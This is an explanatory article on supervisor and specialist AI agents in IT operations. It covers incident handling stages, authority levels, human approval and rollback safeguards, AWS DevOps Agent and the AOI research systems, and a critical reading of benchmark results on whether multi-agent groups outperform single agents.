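# Supervisor and specialist AI agents in operations, and why risky production actions are reviewed before they run

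## What operations agents do, and the terms used here

Operations is the work of keeping a computer service running after its developers release it. An operations agent is a language model that does part of this work. It receives a goal, such as bringing a slow service back to normal, and repeatedly chooses what to observe or do next, using software tools that connect it to the system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two current examples: the SRE agent in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which works across an organisation's infrastructure, and a trial at the telecoms company Telstra, where agents detect an unplanned outage and move critical network applications to healthy hardware. Agents like these act on production, the live system that users depend on. In a common design, one agent directs several others, and actions that could make an outage worse are reviewed before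 they run.

### Operations work and a payment failure

"SRE" stands for site reliability engineering, Google's name for operations work done by software engineers. According to Google's *Introduction*, these engineers are responsible for a service's availability, speed, monitoring, capacity, changes and emergency response. Monitoring software sends them an alert when somebody must act at once and a ticket when action can safely wait a few days. Everything else goes into logs, which people read only when something prompts them to. Google aims for no more than two events per 8-to-12-hour shift, because engineers need time to restore the service and write up what happened. It also finds that engineers with a written playbook repair faults about three times as fast as those who improvise. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes on-call duty as collaborative, driven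 by interruptions and full of handoffs.

Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. Agents change a system when they repair it, so this figure, though from only one company, accounts for much of the caution around them.

An incident is a period in which a live service fails to meet its agreed standard, or is close to failing. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a small incident. A shop releases a new version of its payment service that keeps objects in a cache with no size limit (a cache is a store of data in memory for quick reuse). As memory fills, the program spends more and more time on garbage collection, which clears out memory it no longer needs, and payment calls slow down. The checkout service stops waiting and sends the calls again. Orders time out and customers abandon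 them.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* explains two feedback loops that make this worse than a steady slowdown. In the first, garbage collection takes processor time away from requests, so each request stays open and holds its memory longer, which causes more garbage collection. In the second, retries of failed requests add to the load, so more requests fail. If a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100, it rejects 100. Those are retried a second later along with 10,100 new requests, so 10,200 arrive and 200 fail. A second later, 300 fail. Even a drop in demand to 9,000 requests a second may not end the overload if the server spends much of its capacity on requests that will fail.

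Zhao and colleagues divide incident handling into six stages, which can be illustrated with a failing payment service. *Detecting* means establishing that the service is behaving abnormally, since when and how badly. *Triaging* means grouping the alerts from payment, checkout and the order queue into one incident and giving it a severity and an owner. *Localising* means ranking the places where the cause may lie. The most obvious candidate may be wrong, because checkout may show worse symptoms than the payment service that is slowing it down. *Diagnosing* means explaining how the cache led to the timeouts, with evidence for each step. *Mitigating* means restoring the service. *Learning* comes last, and could mean adding a monitor for cache size or a test that would have stopped the release.

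A system can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. For example, it may correctly rank a service as the most likely source of a failure but misdiagnose what went wrong there. The survey defines a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on. In the payment incident, that is the configuration of the release.

### Restarting and rolling back

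The two obvious repairs for this incident are restarting the payment servers and rolling back the release. A restart empties the servers' memory and speeds up calls, but the servers still run the same release, so their memory will fill again. Google recommends restarting servers caught in a garbage-collection spiral, but warns engineers to identify the source first and to go slowly, a few servers at a time, because a restart can push load onto other machines or leave a service struggling with an empty cache. Rolling back means returning a system to a state recorded before a change. Here, it restores the previous version and removes the cause. Zhao and colleagues count the recovery as complete only when the service meets its standard again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state.

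The restart can still be a reasonable step. Google's practice is to stop the harm first and look for the cause afterwards, so mitigation often comes before diagnosis, whatever the order of the list. Google's *Incident Response* describes a 2017 case that shows the drawback. A bug in version 1.88 of Google Assistant made Google Home speakers fetch voice-recognition files about 50 times more often than they should have, which exceeded a server quota. The team relieved the symptoms three times without knowing the cause. Between these fixes, it let the release continue to spread, and half of users' requests failed over one weekend in June. The problem stopped recurring only after the team found the bug.

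### Agents, supervisors and specialists

Older operations software mostly follows a fixed path: prepared data goes in and a score or a ranking comes out. What distinguishes an agent is that its next step depends on what it has just found. It might query the record of individual requests after noticing slow calls, inspect the latest release if several services remain under suspicion, or stop and hand over to a person. Zhao and colleagues put this formally. The decision at time $t$, written $d_t$, depends on the agent's current view of the candidate causes, everything it has observed so far, the map of which service relies on which, operational knowledge such as playbooks, the tools it has and its permissions. If the decision is an action on the system, it must also satisfy a constraint:

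$$d_t \in A_t^{\text{allowed}}.$$

Here $A_t^{\text{allowed}}$ is the set of actions that the agent may take at that moment without a new human decision. More evidence can make the agent more confident in its diagnosis, but it does not enlarge that set.

When several agents share the work, the supervisor plans it, delegates parts of it, combines the results and decides what happens next. A specialist is an agent with a narrow task and its own instructions, context and tools. For the payment incident, one specialist might search logs and another compare recent releases. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for repairing systems of many small services, splits the work by function instead. A diagnosis agent forms hypotheses and cannot change anything, a planner proposes repairs, and a verifier looks for broken constraints and safer alternatives.

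A group's topology is the pattern of which agents may instruct, inform or check which others. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a literature review, cites work in which the topology and the prompts affected how well a group withstood the failure of one of its agents.

### Reading, writing and authority

A read action only observes the system, and a write action changes it. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) explains that cloud platforms build this difference into their programming interfaces. A "get" call retrieves data, while "post", "put" and "delete" calls create, update and destroy resources. The type of call does not reliably indicate how large the change is. Yang and colleagues asked agents to switch a virtual machine from the "standard" type to the "spot" type. This requires replacing the machine, even though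 it appears to alter only one attribute. The agents that had to take each step themselves failed while trying to save a copy of the old machine. They ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken, but the difficulty comes from the task, so newer agents face it too.

An agent can detect, triage, localise and diagnose a fault using only read actions. If its diagnosis is wrong, it has wasted time and perhaps misled somebody. Mitigation is different because it changes the system. A wrong mitigation adds a second fault to the first and alters the evidence. For example, restarting the payment servers erases the memory that would have shown the overgrown cache.

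A command that runs without error may not have improved anything. *STAIR* (2026), a framework for agents that respond to incidents, uses code to record the results of the relevant health checks before each action, rerun the checks afterwards, and label the action effective, ineffective or high-risk.

An agent's authority level is the strongest action it may take without a new human decision. Zhao and colleagues distinguish five levels, which the payment incident can illustrate.

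| Level | What the system may do | In the payment incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: offline analytic | Score, classify or rank data that somebody supplies | Ranks the payment service as the likeliest culprit |
| 1: copilot | Retrieve, summarise, explain and recommend | Suggests that an engineer look at the latest release |
| 2: read-only investigator | Choose and run its own queries | Traces the slow calls to memory use, and the memory use to the release |
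| 3: supervised operator | Prepare a bounded action, and run it once a person has approved it | Prepares the rollback and waits for an engineer's consent |
| 4: bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and run reversible actions from a pre-approved set | Rolls the release back, because the set includes that action |

An agent's authority is separate from its ability. A simple controller that may run one pre-approved restart has more authority than a skilled investigator that can only read, and adding agents to a system does not raise its level of authority. The protection around a system has to grow with its level. Zhao and colleagues ask for query budgets, an audit trail and a stopping rule at level 2. At level 4, they ask for a trial on a small part of the system first, a test of the result and an off switch for the agent. Only two of the 22 systems they audited could write to a live service,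 both within narrow limits.

### Reflection, fixed checks, approval and rollback

Imagine that an agent has proposed rolling back the payment release. Four safeguards may now apply, and it is easy to confuse them.

In reflection, a model re-examines a proposed action, its own or another agent's, before the action runs. The review might show that memory use started to climb a day before the release blamed for it, which would mean the diagnosis behind the proposal is wrong. A fixed list of rules probably wouldn't include that check. But the reviewer is also a language model, and Zhao and colleagues point out that a coherent explanation does not establish that a diagnosis is correct or a repair is safe.

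A fixed check is a test run by ordinary program code, which gives the same verdict on the same input. It can reliably determine whether the earlier version still exists or whether another repair is already under way on the same servers, but it covers only the conditions its programmers foresaw.

Approval is a person's decision to let the action go ahead. That person may know things the tools don't show, and is accountable for the outcome. Approval also takes time during an outage.

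Reflection, fixed checks and approval are all forms of review, because they examine an action before it runs. Rollback happens after the action has affected users, and limits how long a mistake lasts. The term covers both a repair that undoes the developers' change, as in the payment incident, and a safeguard that undoes an agent's own change. The operation may be identical, and in both cases it is a write action that can fail or leave the problem unfixed.

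*Rebooting Microreboot* describes a design that combines code and models. The planner can express only seven kinds of action. A small fixed program checks each proposal's scope, type of effect and conflicts with other actions. If it rejects a proposal, it reports which constraint was broken, and the planner may try up to three times. Only proposals that pass these checks reach the verifier agent, which approves or rejects them with reasons. The designers base their case for safety on the restricted actions and the fixed program, not on trust in the agents. That seems a sound basis, although a valid restart at a bad moment can still do harm, and catching that is left to the verifier.

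### Two older ideas

The control loop behind these agents goes back to autonomic computing. In 2001 IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), described what self-managing systems might look like. Each component would have a manager program that monitors it, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes the plan, using shared knowledge at every step. Kephart and Chess expected these programs to collect information at first, later to advise, and eventually to make and carry out lower-level decisions, which is close to the ladder of authority levels. They also described a rollback in which tests find faulty output minutes after an upgrade to an accounting system, and the system returns to the old version while another component looks for the cause.

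The supervisor's role has a human precedent in the incident commander. Firefighters set up the Incident Command System in 1968 to manage wildfires, and technology companies later adapted it to computer failures. In the version described in Google's *Managing Incidents*, the commander keeps track of the overall situation, assigns roles and holds any role not yet assigned. Only the operations team may modify the system. Google illustrates the need for this rule with a fictional engineer who deploys a simple change he is sure will help, without telling the colleague in charge. The servers crash after restarting with the change. Some agent designs follow the same rule. In STRATUS, a multi-agent repair system that Zhao and colleagues review, a repair agent makes the changes and the other agents have read-only access.

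## How a supervisor agent delegates to specialists

Even if only one agent may change the system, the supervisor can divide the investigation among the others during the incident. It decides what it needs to find out, writes an instruction for each specialist and works from their answers. One pass through these steps is a delegation cycle, and even a small incident can take two or three.

### A delegation cycle in the payment incident

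Suppose the faulty payment release went out at 13:05 and has reached six of the eight payment servers. At 14:20 an alert reports that orders are timing out at checkout. The supervisor first works out which services show symptoms and what changed shortly before. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its operations agent, AWS DevOps Agent, starts the same way and then follows a map of dependencies outwards from the failing service.

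Next the supervisor considers three possible causes: a faulty release, more customer orders than the payment service can handle, and a slowdown in the service's database. Each predicts something the others don't. If the release is faulty, trouble should have started only after 13:05, and the two servers still on the old version should be healthy. If demand is the cause, customer orders should have risen before payment calls slowed. If the database is the cause, its queries should have slowed first.

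The supervisor turns each prediction into a brief, which is the instruction a specialist works from. The specialist may know nothing else about the incident, so the brief has to be complete. The one for the release might look like this:

| Part of the brief | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find out when memory use on the payment servers began to climb, and on which servers |
| Scope | The eight payment servers and no other service |
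| Time window | 11:00 to 14:20 today, with the same hours last week for comparison |
| Permitted tools | Read-only queries of server metrics and garbage-collection logs |
| Form of answer | At most five findings, each with a time, a server and the query behind it; evidence against the release under its own heading |
| Stopping rule | Stop after ten queries or five minutes, and list what remains unknown |

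The goal is to find out when memory began to climb. A goal like "confirm that the release caused the slowdown" would encourage the specialist to look for evidence supporting a conclusion the supervisor has already reached. The specialist needs a stopping rule because it can't see the rest of the investigation and so can't tell when its answer is good enough. The line about tools is only text, so the specialist's credentials have to enforce it.

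The three hypotheses need different data and none of the checks depends on another, so the supervisor can start three specialists in parallel. Checking one hypothesis at a time might take fewer queries, because the first answer could make the other checks unnecessary. But it also raises the risk of stopping too early. AWS says one of the most common reasons for slow investigations is that an engineer forms a theory, finds one piece of evidence for it and stops looking.

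A few minutes later the first specialist sends back something like this:

> Memory use was steady on all eight servers until 13:05. Since then it has climbed on the six with the new release and stayed flat on the other two. On the six, garbage collection rose from 3% of processor time at 13:00 to 45% at 14:15. Requests to the payment service have also risen since about 13:50, which is evidence against the release being the cause. I don't know what is filling the memory. I used seven queries and have attached them all.

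The supervisor now has to reconcile this with the other answers. The second specialist reports that customer orders are level and that the extra requests come from the checkout service retrying failed calls. The extra load is therefore a result of the slowdown and does not support the demand hypothesis. The third specialist finds the database working at its normal speed. The release is the only remaining hypothesis, though nobody has yet explained how it fills the memory.

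So the supervisor briefs a specialist that can read source code, asking it to compare the two versions. The specialist finds the cache with no size limit. This brief had to come after the first round, because until then the supervisor had little reason to single out the payment code.

The supervisor can now propose rolling back the release and attach the evidence. If the specialists had contradicted each other and no further query seemed likely to settle the matter, it should have escalated, which means handing the incident to a person with the findings so far. It should also escalate when the repair exceeds its authority.

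### Reasons for separate specialists

A supervisor agent delegates partly because a model's context, the text it works from at a given step, has limited room. Developers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and server logs fill it quickly. In AWS's *From AI agent prototype to product*, an engineer on the DevOps Agent team explains that the supervisor delegates tasks that benefit from compression. The specialist reads thousands of log records in a fresh context and returns only the relevant ones. If it leaves out something important, the supervisor may never receive it.

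To measure this trade-off, AWS engineers record how many of the relevant signals each specialist found, how many irrelevant ones it passed on, how long it took, how many tokens it used, and how many tokens the brief and the answer took up in the lead agent's context. They run the same scenario seven times before changing anything. In one test, the specialist found four of the six relevant signals on the first run and passed on one irrelevant signal, while on the seventh it found five and passed on none. A supervisor that asks only once may therefore miss a third of the evidence even when the brief is sound. Some token savings come from simple changes, such as removing a single pointer field from each log record, which could halve the tokens the logs used.

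Specialists can also have different tools. A network specialist needs routing tables, and a cloud cost specialist needs bills. Loading every tool into one agent lengthens its instructions and gives it more chances to pick the wrong one. AWS now offers both kinds of specialist in preview and lets customers add their own. It advertises that its specialists join an investigation "with full context", whereas its log reader starts fresh. Full context avoids the need to explain the incident again, but it gives the specialist more to read and passes on the lead agent's current theory.

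Separate agents can hold separate permissions too. An agent that reads logs has no need to restart servers.

The last reason to delegate is that specialists can gather independent evidence. In the payment incident, the memory readings, order counts and database timings come from different instruments, so one broken instrument would not mislead all three specialists. Three agents reading the same graph would add much less. Designers can also use different models. Kiro's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* describes a system that has models from three providers judge ambiguous questions in parallel and looks for more evidence when they disagree. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the models may share a mistake or may all have received the same faulty brief.

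### Three ways to choose the next agent

After each answer, the system must determine which agent acts next. In the loosest arrangement, a model makes that choice freely. AWS's lead agent, for example, writes its own investigation plan and decides what to delegate. This suits failures that nobody foresaw. In the payment incident, no designer had to anticipate that a question about memory would lead to a comparison of source code. But the model's behavior is also less predictable. It may repeat a query, skip a check or stop too early on one run but not the next. In an AWS test where the fault was a missing permission for a message queue, the agent passed one of three attempts. AWS doesn't attribute this to free delegation, but free delegation makes such failures harder to trace. One sample investigation contains 454 recorded operations, nested seven levels deep, over 25 minutes.

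STRATUS uses the strictest arrangement, a fixed state machine. Program code defines states, such as "diagnosing" and "repairing", and the conditions for moving between them, so the same finding always leads to the same next step. Designers can list every possible path before an incident and check, for example, that none leads to a repair without a diagnosis first. But the machine can follow only the paths that someone wrote. If it has no state for comparing releases and goes straight from naming a faulty service to restarting it, the payment servers will restart and fill up again.

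In the third option, code defines a fixed graph of possible moves and a model chooses among them. At each turn in the AOI runtime, the coordinating agent can send a read-only agent to investigate, send another agent to make a repair, or submit an answer. Results return by the same route and permissions stay the same whichever move it picks. The model can still choose badly, for example by attempting a repair on the second turn. AOI's graph also allows only one kind of move per turn, so AOI would probably check the three payment hypotheses one after another.

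These arrangements can be combined. In the system Kiro's article describes, a plain program watches the ticket queues and starts one session per ticket. Within each session, a lead investigator on the strongest available model gets help from cheaper agents. AWS also runs its outer stages in a fixed order of triage, investigation and mitigation. It seems sensible to use code for steps that would be dangerous to skip and a model where the best next question depends on the last answer. The test results below can't confirm this, because the systems they compare differ in several other ways.

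### AWS DevOps Agent

AWS released DevOps Agent as a preview in December 2025 (AWS, 2025) and made it generally available on 31 March 2026, by which time it also supported systems in Microsoft's Azure cloud and in customers' own data centres (AWS, 2026). AWS compares the lead agent to an incident commander and calls the specialists sub-agents.

Before any incident, the agent builds a map of the customer's application from infrastructure templates, resource labels, traffic between services, and records of which deployment put which code where. When alerts arrive, the triage stage groups those that seem to come from the same event. An operator who disagrees can separate them and start a second investigation.

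In the investigation stage, the agent collects metrics with a healthy baseline, logs, traces of individual requests and a timeline of recent changes. It uses these to generate several competing hypotheses and looks for evidence for and against each one. It labels a confirmed finding "cause" or "root cause" depending on its place in the chain of events, and a finding it can't connect to the incident remains a "hypothesis". A journal records the steps, and an operator can redirect the work at any point.

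AWS illustrates this with a checkout service that slows down at peak hours. The agent considers three possible causes. The first is a configuration change made 20 minutes before the slowdown began, but it affected only how much detail the logs contain, so the agent rules it out. The second is the payment gateway, which is slow, but it slowed down after the checkout service did, so the agent classes it as a symptom. The third is the pool of database connections, which is 94% full. Its usage rose when the slowdown began and no evidence contradicts it as the cause, so AWS identifies it as the root cause.

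The first two steps use counter-evidence well, but the third is weaker. A connection pool can fill up when something else is slow, because each request then holds its connection for longer. The payment incident could fill a pool this way, so the nearly full pool may be only an intermediate cause. The agent rejected the gateway by checking which problem came first, and it should do the same for whatever filled the pool. AWS's account gives no figure for how often the search for counter-evidence changes the answer.

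AWS tests whether the agent reaches its answers properly. In one scenario, engineers deploy a code change that removes a service's permission to write to storage, and the symptoms appear several dependencies away. The agent passes only if it identifies the faulty deployment and cites the right evidence. A second language model compares the agent's report with the known answer, because correct reports may be worded very differently.

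The investigation ends with a repair plan that includes a strategy, step-by-step instructions, checks to run beforehand, criteria for success and a way to undo the change. In AWS's account of mid-2026, the agent could open tickets and support cases, but an operator had to carry out the repair. AWS said this was deliberate because it considered applying a fix under pressure the most dangerous moment of an incident.

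That restriction no longer holds. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a set of permissions for operator-approved changes, dates from 23 June, and AWS released the feature on 25 August. Takayama tested it three days later in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (2026). The customer first creates a role that caps what the agent may do. An operator must then approve each change, and the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only that change. The operation must also be on a list that AWS maintains. The agent will not delete resources, even if the role permits it and the operator agrees.

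Takayama tested the agent on two staged faults. In the first, a deleted firewall rule cut an application off from its database. The agent investigated and recommended restoring the rule, but it couldn't do so itself because that action was not on AWS's list. The second fault was a missing network route. The agent asked for approval and added the route, and the application recovered. Two tests are too few to judge how reliable the agent is.

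MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that AWS presented AWS Ops Agent as the next stage of DevOps Agent, and AWS's product page now lists DevOps Agent under the new name. According to that page, customers define which actions the agent may take and approve them before they run, and the agent then checks that the problem is gone. This makes it a supervised operator, level 3 on the scale of Zhao and colleagues. When a repair needs new code, the agent writes instructions for a separate coding agent, so delegation continues beyond the investigation.

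The product can also delegate between teams. Each team's agent works in its own "Agent Space", with its own map, history and access. When an incident involves more than one team, a feature called constellations brings in the other teams' spaces.

In early results reported by AWS, nine teams at Amazon Ads got an automated root-cause analysis for 86% of their tickets on average, while investigation time fell by 58% and time to resolution by 33%. Time to resolution probably fell less because finding the cause is only part of the job. These are a vendor's figures for its sister teams, and they include no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the agent.

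### The AOI runtime

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system called Autonomous Operations Intelligence. Its designers separated the agents by both whether they may change the system and what they may see.

| Agent | Job | Access to the running system | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Tracks hypotheses and chooses the next step | None | The task list and compressed findings |
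| Probe | Runs diagnostic commands | Read only | The task list |
| Executor | Makes repairs | Write, using commands from an approved list | The task list |
| Compressor | Shortens the output of the commands | None | Raw output |

Each turn has four stages. The Observer chooses a move and writes an instruction. The Probe or the Executor carries it out and stores the raw output. The Compressor removes repeated log lines using ordinary code, then has a language model condense the rest to fit a fixed number of tokens. Finally, the platform saves the result for the next turn, and the Observer adds a summary of the turn before to its long-term record. At turn $n$, the Observer therefore works from

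$$(H_{n-2},\; C_{n-1}), \qquad H_{n-2} = \{S_1, S_2, \dots, S_{n-2}\},$$

where $S_i$ is its summary of turn $i$ and $C_{n-1}$ is the compressed output of the previous turn. At turn five of the payment incident, it would have short summaries of turns one to three and fuller findings from turn four. The Compressor starts afresh every time so that its errors don't build up. The Observer's summaries have no such protection, and a mistake in $S_1$ stays in the record until the end.

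Before making a repair, the Executor can ask the Probe for one round of checks. If a command fails, the Executor analyses the failure and writes a corrected command.

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested the runtime on AIOpsLab, a benchmark of 86 tasks in which agents deal with faults in three applications on live test clusters. They compared it with STRATUS, running both systems on GPT-4o-mini and on Qwen3-14B, a small open model that a company can host on its own machines. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

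| Model and scoring | System | Detection (32 tasks) | Localisation (28) | Root cause (13) | Mitigation (13) | All (86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one run | STRATUS | 78.1 | 25.0 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one run | AOI | 90.6 | 32.1 | 38.5 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, average of five runs | STRATUS | 41.3 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, average of five runs | AOI | 66.9 | 27.9 | 7.7 | 23.1 | 38.6 |
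| Qwen3-14B, best of five runs | STRATUS | 75.0 | 32.1 | 7.7 | 15.4 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, best of five runs | AOI | 100 | 53.6 | 30.8 | 46.2 | 66.3 |

The paper's headline figure, the 66.3% in the last row, is a "best of five" score, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. An operator has no answer key to identify the successful attempt, and a failed repair can leave the system in a worse state for the next one. The 38.6% average better indicates what a single attempt would achieve. AOI still leads STRATUS overall under every scoring method, so the advantage looks real on this benchmark.

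Its cause is less clear. Yang, Chen and colleagues credit the separation of reading from writing, which lets the system investigate freely and keeps it from attempting repairs too early. This is plausible, particularly for mitigation, where they saw STRATUS damage the system's state with premature repairs. But AOI also differs from STRATUS in its compression, its memory and how it chooses the next agent, and this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference.

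A second experiment concerns the quality of the briefs. The researchers trained the Observer on 23 tasks with a method called group relative policy optimisation. For each situation the Observer writes four candidate decisions, and each gets a score $R_i$, mostly from a judging model. Training then favours the candidates with a high relative score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is the average score of the four, $\sigma$ is their spread and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The choice between investigating, repairing and submitting makes up 10% of the score. The reasoning in the instruction counts for 30%, and so does aiming it at the right part of the system. In effect, the designers treated writing a good brief as six times as important as picking the right agent.

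On the other 63 tasks, the system solved 42.9% after training, up from 33.7%. Detection rose from 65.5% to 90.9%, but localisation fell from 22.7% to 18.2%. Mitigation stayed at 14.3%, or one of seven tasks. The researchers explain that the Executor writes the repair commands, so a better Observer doesn't directly improve them. Seven tasks is a very small sample, but the explanation fits the design and implies that a supervisor's good judgement can't make up for a specialist's lack of skill.

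They also report that the trained system beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model working as a single agent, by one task, solving 27 to Sonnet's 26 (41.3%). The 23 training tasks were all ones Sonnet had solved, so excluding them from the test put Sonnet at a disadvantage. Sonnet solved 57.0% of the full set of 86 tasks.

Every configuration of AOI in the study failed on the same 29 of the 86 tasks. Some of these needed knowledge of a particular tool, and others required tracing a fault through several services. Yang, Chen and colleagues suggest that such limits are stable enough for operators to learn which incidents to send straight to a person.

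### A different system called AOI

In *AOI*, a different team, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), uses the same abbreviation for AI-Oriented Operations. Their system also has an Observer, a read-only Probe and an Executor, but it uses an adaptive scheduler to choose between further investigation and repair, based on the current state of the system, the dependencies between tasks and past incidents.

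Bai and colleagues offer a proof in support of the scheduler. Under certain assumptions, and with high probability after enough rounds $T$,

$$J(\pi_T) \le J(\pi^{*}_{\text{static}}) + \epsilon.$$

Here $J$ is the expected time to complete the work, $\pi_T$ is the adaptive scheduler, $\pi^{*}_{\text{static}}$ is the best schedule that never adapts, and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable gap. The number of rounds grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the gap takes four times as many. The paper presents this as a reason to prefer adaptive scheduling to fixed rules. But the inequality shows only that the adaptive scheduler will eventually be not much slower than the best fixed one. It doesn't show that adapting is faster, and it has no bearing on whether a repair is safe. The result also assumes a limit on how much the scheduler loses while it learns.

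In the reported results, the system completed 94.2% of its tasks and cut the average time to resolution by 34.4% compared with the strongest alternative. These figures cover both AIOpsLab simulations and scenarios the team built from Loghub, a public collection of system logs, so the 94.2% is not directly comparable with the other AOI's 66.3%.

Bai and colleagues also report that their compressor shortens the context by 72.4% and keeps 92.8% of the diagnostic information. The missing 7% could matter more than its size suggests because, as they point out, an early observation often becomes decisive only after later evidence arrives, and the compressor selects what to keep before then.

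## When several specialists do better than one agent

A supervisor uses tokens and time on every brief it writes and every answer it reads, and evidence can get lost at each handover. A group of specialists is therefore worth using only if it handles an incident better than one agent would have. This is hard to test fairly because the group often has more tokens or better instructions than the single agent, and either advantage could raise its score even if dividing the work didn't help.

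### Parallel and sequential tasks on an equal budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to remove both advantages. They gave every arrangement the same tools, task prompts and budget, on average about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. They used six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

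The study compared a single agent with four multi-agent topologies. In the centralised one, a supervisor hands out the work and combines the answers. Independent agents work without contact, and the system joins their answers end to end. Decentralised agents debate until they agree. The hybrid topology has a supervisor but also lets the specialists exchange some messages directly.

The table shows the average results for the single agent, and how much better or worse two of the topologies did relative to it.

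| Task set | What the agent has to do | Solved by a single agent | Change with a supervisor | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Answer an entry-level analyst's questions | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find information spread over many web pages | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Carry out common office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
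| Terminal-Bench | Administer systems, and do security and machine-learning tasks, from a command line | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | Craft objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all tasks and topologies, but individual results varied very widely.

The records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. On a finance question, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and then went from source to source without covering enough of them. The supervisor had one specialist read regulatory news, another read filings and a third assess the effect on the company's operations. None of them needed the others' answers. In PlanCraft, a single agent built a diorite wall in three turns: it looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. The supervisor split this task into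 three jobs: looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting. Only the crafting job was necessary, and the messages used up tokens that the agents needed for planning.

In the payment incident, the checks on memory, customer orders and the database resemble the finance question. Rolling back the release server by server is more like PlanCraft, because each step depends on how the last one went.

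Terminal-Bench is the closest of the six to operations, and there the supervisor lowered the success rate from 34.4% to 27.8%. I would not put much weight on the exact size of that drop, if only because each model attempted just 20 tasks. The success rate for a single model and topology is therefore uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

Averaging over eight models helps only partly, since they all attempted the same 20 tasks.

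Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination stops paying once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from a regression in which the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P.$$

Here $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at $P = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, or a success rate of roughly 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The term with $P$ is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same task set. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent's success rate was below 45%, yet adding a supervisor still hurt performance.

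The 45% line is therefore only a rule of thumb. The tendency behind it is plausible, though, because an agent that already solves most tasks leaves little for other agents to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working alone, scored above 45% on the AIOpsLab tasks, and newer models are stronger.

Another of their conclusions, that working in groups hurts performance most on tasks with many tools, fits their data badly. Workbench has the most tools, 16, and decentralised groups did 5.6% better there than single agents. Terminal-Bench has only two, and the supervisor did much worse. The experiment also doesn't test one of the main reasons for having specialists. Its agents differed only in their role prompts and, in some runs, model size, whereas a network specialist in operations would have a narrower set of tools than a generalist.

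The results favour a supervisor over agents that work without contact with each other. Independent agents left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% for supervised agents. Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and supervised agents 4.4 times, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. Across all six task sets, independent groups failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and supervised groups failed about as often as single agents.

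When the researchers mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus, strong specialists under a weak supervisor did better than weak specialists under a strong one in all three model families. This agrees with the AOI experiment, where a better-trained Observer couldn't make up for an Executor that wrote poor repair commands.

### Written procedures and separate roles

Operations teams often have written procedures for diagnosing faults. When a group of agents is given these procedures, its advantage over a single agent may come mostly from the procedures. In *Flow-of-Action*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a group and tested it on 90 faults of nine types that they injected into a demonstration web shop. The group scored 64.01% with GPT-4-Turbo, while a single agent on the same model scored 35.50% using ReAct, a simple loop of thinking, acting and observing.

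The paper's summary calls this localisation accuracy, but each figure is the average of two scores. For finding the faulty component, the group scored 70.89% and the single agent 47.67%. For naming the type of fault, they scored 57.12% and 23.33%. The scoring is also lenient. For locations, it is

$$\frac{L_c - 0.1\,L_i}{L_t},$$

where $L_c$ is the number of correct answers, $L_i$ the number of incorrect ones and $L_t$ the number of true locations. A system may name up to three causes, so one that names the right component and two wrong ones still scores 80% for that incident.

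The main agent in Flow-of-Action searches a library for a procedure that fits the incident. A second agent turns the procedure into code, which runs from start to finish so that no step gets skipped. A third suggests a handful of next actions with reasons, a fourth compares the findings with past incidents, and a judge agent considers whether the agents have found the root cause. The main agent makes the final choice of action.

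Pei and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, so the scores are lower.

| Version | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 54.06% |
| Without the judge | 35.00% |
| Without the agent that compares findings with past incidents | 34.39% |
| Without the agent that suggests actions | 33.67% |
| With the procedures, but without instructions for using them | 27.50% |
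| Without the procedures | 15.39% |
| Single agent using ReAct | 19.17% |

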